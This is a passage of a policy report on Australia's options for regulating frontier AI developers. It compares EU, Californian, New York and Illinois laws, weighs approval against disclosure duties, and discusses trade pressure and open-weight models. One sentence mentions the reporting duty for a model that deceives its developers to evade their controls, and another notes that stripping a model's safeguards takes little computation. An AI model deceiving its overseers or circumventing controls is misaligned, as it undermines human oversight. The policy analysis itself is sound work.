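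Both companies then paid publishers. A Treasury review in 2022 counted more than 30 agreements, and Rod Sims, who led the competition regulator when it designed the code, valued them at over A$200 million a year. But the government never formally applied the code to either company, and in March 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced it would not renew its deals. When Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Meta blocked news there for more than two years. So Facebook's threat had been real, and Meta kept paying in Australia only while it thought the deals were worthwhile.

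The eSafety Commissioner has had mixed results against X, formerly Twitter. In April 2024, after a stabbing in a Sydney church, eSafety ordered X to remove 65 posts containing video of the attack. X hid the posts from users in Australia but refused to remove them worldwide. In May, the Federal Court declined to extend an injunction against X. Justice Geoffrey Kennett thought it unreasonable for an Australian notice to control what people in every other country could see, and noted evidence that an American court was very unlikely to enforce such an order. eSafety dropped the case in June.

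Its other case against X is a closer precedent for a transparency duty. In February 2023 eSafety required Twitter to answer questions about how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. It considered the answers inadequate and issued a penalty notice for A$610,500. X argued that the duty had ended when Twitter merged into a new company. The Federal Court rejected this in October 2024, and X lost its appeal in July 2025. The courts were willing to make an American company answer an Australian regulator's questions, but settling whether X had to answer took more than two years from the original deadline, and a frontier model could be obsolete by then.

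The rules barring children under 16 from social media had the quickest effect. They began on 10 December 2025, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. All ten platforms eSafety had named stayed in Australia and agreed to comply, although Reddit also challenged the law in the High Court. By mid-January, eSafety reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so the total must include duplicate and abandoned accounts. The removals show that the companies acted, but the total doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media.

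Supporters of a frontier law find this history encouraging, since the platforms complained but mostly did what Australia asked. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* argues that countries can put similar conditions on AI companies, which are counting on growth in wealthy markets like Australia. Sceptics can point to the amendments Facebook won, the deals Meta abandoned and the worldwide order that eSafety couldn't get. These readings are compatible, because foreign companies have usually obeyed rules about what they do for Australian users, especially when compliance cost them little, while Australia has had much less success controlling what they do for users elsewhere.

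### Duties that developers already have

An Australian Act would join existing laws on frontier models. The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have for large frontier developers. New York's original bill was quite different from California's, but an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois then passed a law based on both and added a compulsory audit.

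| Law | Threshold | Deadline for reporting incidents | Independent checks | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a decision by the European Commission | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on the harm | The Commission can examine a model; the code calls for outside evaluators in many cases | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
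| California | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above US$500 million in annual revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | US$1 million per violation |
| New York | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Same as California | US$1 million, then US$3 million for later violations |
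| Illinois | Same as California | Same as New York | Same as California, plus an annual audit from 2028 | Same as New York |

A developer with US$20 billion in annual revenue could face a penalty of up to US$600 million in the EU, but at most US$1 million per violation in California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that California scales its penalties to the severity of the violation, so many would be smaller. If the Californian law works, it will be mainly because companies care about their reputations or don't want to be caught breaking the law.

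A developer could meet much of the proposed Australian duty on safety frameworks by sending the Australian government the framework it already publishes in California. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this kind of rule. Australia would gain little by requiring a different document, apart from an added page on how the company handles incidents that affect Australians.

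Foreign incident reports would be a poor substitute for Australian ones. The American laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than US$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report if such a risk materialises, if a model deceives them to get around their controls, and in a few similar cases. All three laws would probably have excluded the Medicare breach, so Australia needs its own definition. It could still use New York's deadline. The Straits Times reported in September that an Australian reporting duty might copy an existing 72-hour rule for companies that suffer an intrusion.

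Independent evaluation would also require new work. The Illinois auditor will check whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass. The EU's rules come closer to independent evaluation because the Commission can examine the model itself, but its findings won't automatically reach the AISI.

On security during development, the American laws require large developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The summaries could reveal problems with models the public never sees. California and Illinois exempt them from their public records laws, so Australia would have to ask the developer for a copy. Parliament could require developers to provide one at almost no cost to them.

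According to KPMG, the US state laws let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. Australia could accept foreign reports on the same terms. However, the Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI, and Congress or the courts might override these laws. An Australian Act should therefore impose its own duty and accept foreign reports as one way of meeting it, so that the duty would remain if the state laws were overridden.

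### When a developer would withhold a model

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer makes an annual profit of A$200 million from Australia, and an Australian transparency duty would reduce that by A$20 million. The developer would complain but still earn A$180 million, so it would have no financial reason to leave.

Now suppose Australia requires approval before release, approval takes three months, and delaying the model worldwide for that long would cost A$1 billion. The table shows the developer's profit from Australia for the year, minus any loss elsewhere.

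| What the developer does | Result |
|---|---|
| Complies with a disclosure duty and releases on time | A$180 million |
| Releases on time elsewhere and three months late in Australia, losing a quarter of its Australian profit | A$130 million |
| Delays the release worldwide until Australia approves | A loss of A$820 million |
| Leaves Australia | Zero |

A developer would not choose the third option for the sake of the Australian market. A 90-day worldwide delay would cost it A$1 billion, or about A$11 million a day, so it would rather leave Australia than wait more than about 16 days. If it could withhold only the new model and keep half its Australian profit by selling the old one, it would wait only nine days.

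The developer would usually choose the second option, because approval in Australia need not delay a release in America. Australians would then get new models late, as Jay says Europeans did with Claude. The delay might be worth accepting for protection from a chatbot that harms its own users. It offers much less protection from cyberattacks and could even make Australia less safe, because a criminal overseas could use the new model against an Australian hospital while the hospital's security staff were still waiting for it.

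Disclosure avoids most of this problem because a company can file a report on the day it releases a model. Some groups usually wary of regulation accept it for similar reasons. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* prefers California's current law to the "heavy-handed" bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Both groups favour free markets, so their support for a compulsory rule is more persuasive than a safety campaign's would be. But that support does not extend to an Australian version, which would add to the number of laws a developer has to follow.

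Supporters of approval can reasonably reply that Australia need not act alone. If six countries, each as profitable for developers as Australia, accepted one joint approval, developers would have A$1.08 billion at stake after compliance costs, slightly more than the cost of the worldwide delay. The Lowy Institute similarly argues that a company could dismiss one country's concerns but would struggle to ignore a bloc.

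Until such a bloc exists, Australia could require developers to give the AISI access to models for testing before release, with a short time limit on the testing. If the AISI tested a model at the same time as American and British evaluators, the requirement might not delay the release at all. The regulator could also have the power to suspend a model in Australia if the results were bad enough, though it could not veto the model's release worldwide.

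### Investment and American trade pressure

The government also has leverage because developers want to build in Australia. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI has a partner for a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney and Anthropic has one for a 2.16-gigawatt project in Queensland. Both projects still needed approvals in September. *From Principles to Power Points*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, described Albanese's July speech as a clear signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions.

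The developers can bargain too. Anthropic reportedly warned that its planned investments depended on clarity about copyright and its legal obligations, according to Computer Weekly's *Australia launches Office of AI to drive world-first national framework* (2026). Asking for clarity is different from asking for no rules. Australia had already refused to let Anthropic and OpenAI use copyright material without licences, and neither company had abandoned its Australian plans when The Straits Times reported the refusal. But the government weakens its bargaining position by showing how much it wants the investment. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026) reports that Australia's cyber chief was pushing both companies to train models there.

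President Trump could take away much of this leverage. In November he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas, the Lowy Institute noted. If those companies stopped building in Australia, conditions on training models there would apply to almost nobody. Conditions on selling models to Australians would still work because the threat was only about data centres, so there is good reason to attach the main duties to sales.

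American technology companies have also tried to use trade policy against Australian rules. In March 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, urged Trump to bring the news bargaining code into the trade dispute with Australia. Its submission also complained about Australia's proposed regulation of high-risk AI models, according to The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025). The article recommended an AI safety institute partly because it would carry less political risk than an AI Act.

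US trade pressure can work. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Australia sells more than A$20 billion of goods to the United States each year, so even a small tariff could cost more than a frontier law. That cost would fall on exporters such as beef producers, who have no say in how OpenAI tests its models.

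Australia has been less willing to give way than Canada was. Washington objected to the under-16 rules and called the plans for a digital duty of care "censorship", but the Australian government went ahead with both. Henry Fraser, the Queensland technology law researcher, told The Straits Times that the government either didn't expect a backlash or had decided that domestic support for action mattered more. Johanna Weaver, who runs the Tech Policy Design Institute and was Australia's chief cyber negotiator at the United Nations, thought Australia's record put it in a position to lead a campaign for better guardrails, but she was less sure how the United States would respond.

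Critics could reasonably say that Australia hasn't yet faced the full consequences of its technology laws, and that a frontier law would affect companies the White House considers strategically important. Supporters can answer that three American states already require much of what Australia wants, which makes it harder to call a disclosure duty an attack on American business. This may not persuade the administration, which also opposes the state laws. A neutral threshold would help more. If the law covered every developer whose models met the same capability threshold, it would apply to Chinese companies as well as American ones, and the United States would have a weaker claim of discrimination.

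### Models that anyone can download

Most of these methods fail against open-weight models, because the developer may have no Australian customers and users don't need its permission to run a copy. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, takes up about 700 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary portable drive. The Australian Government banned DeepSeek's products from its own devices in February 2025. The ban kept official information away from the company's app, but anyone else in Australia could still download the model and run it on rented computers.

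Staggered release doesn't help here either. A company can offer a hosted model to Americans in March and Australians in June, but it can't publish weights in only one country. To satisfy an Australian approval rule for an open-weight model, the developer in the example above would have to delay the model worldwide, which it would refuse to do.

Thresholds based on training computation can also miss capable foreign models. DeepSeek published the figures needed to estimate the computation used to train V3. Multiplying the 37 billion parameters active at each step by 14.8 trillion units of training text, and then by the usual factor of six, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of the American one, so a law that copied either would not have covered V3, which was among the best open models of its time. Removing a model's safeguards later takes far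 less computation, and the US$500 million revenue test would exempt most people who do this from the heavier American duties.

In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) treats this as a distinct gap in the law and calls for stronger safeguards for "irreversible release". It also lists the lack of statutory powers to obtain models. The AISI can download an open-weight model once the developer has published it, but it needs access earlier, when its test results could still change the decision to publish.

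Opponents of a frontier law can argue that it would burden the companies that cooperate while people who want to do harm switch to open models. An Australian law can't do much to stop a determined criminal from doing that. Supporters can reply that most businesses rent models from cloud companies instead of running their own copies. Those cloud companies have Australian data centres, staff and bank accounts, and Parliament could forbid them to host a model that had failed a serious safety test. The same rule could apply to operators of hospitals and power stations. It would keep a model with poor safeguards out of important Australian systems, although it wouldn't stop somebody overseas from using that model to attack them.
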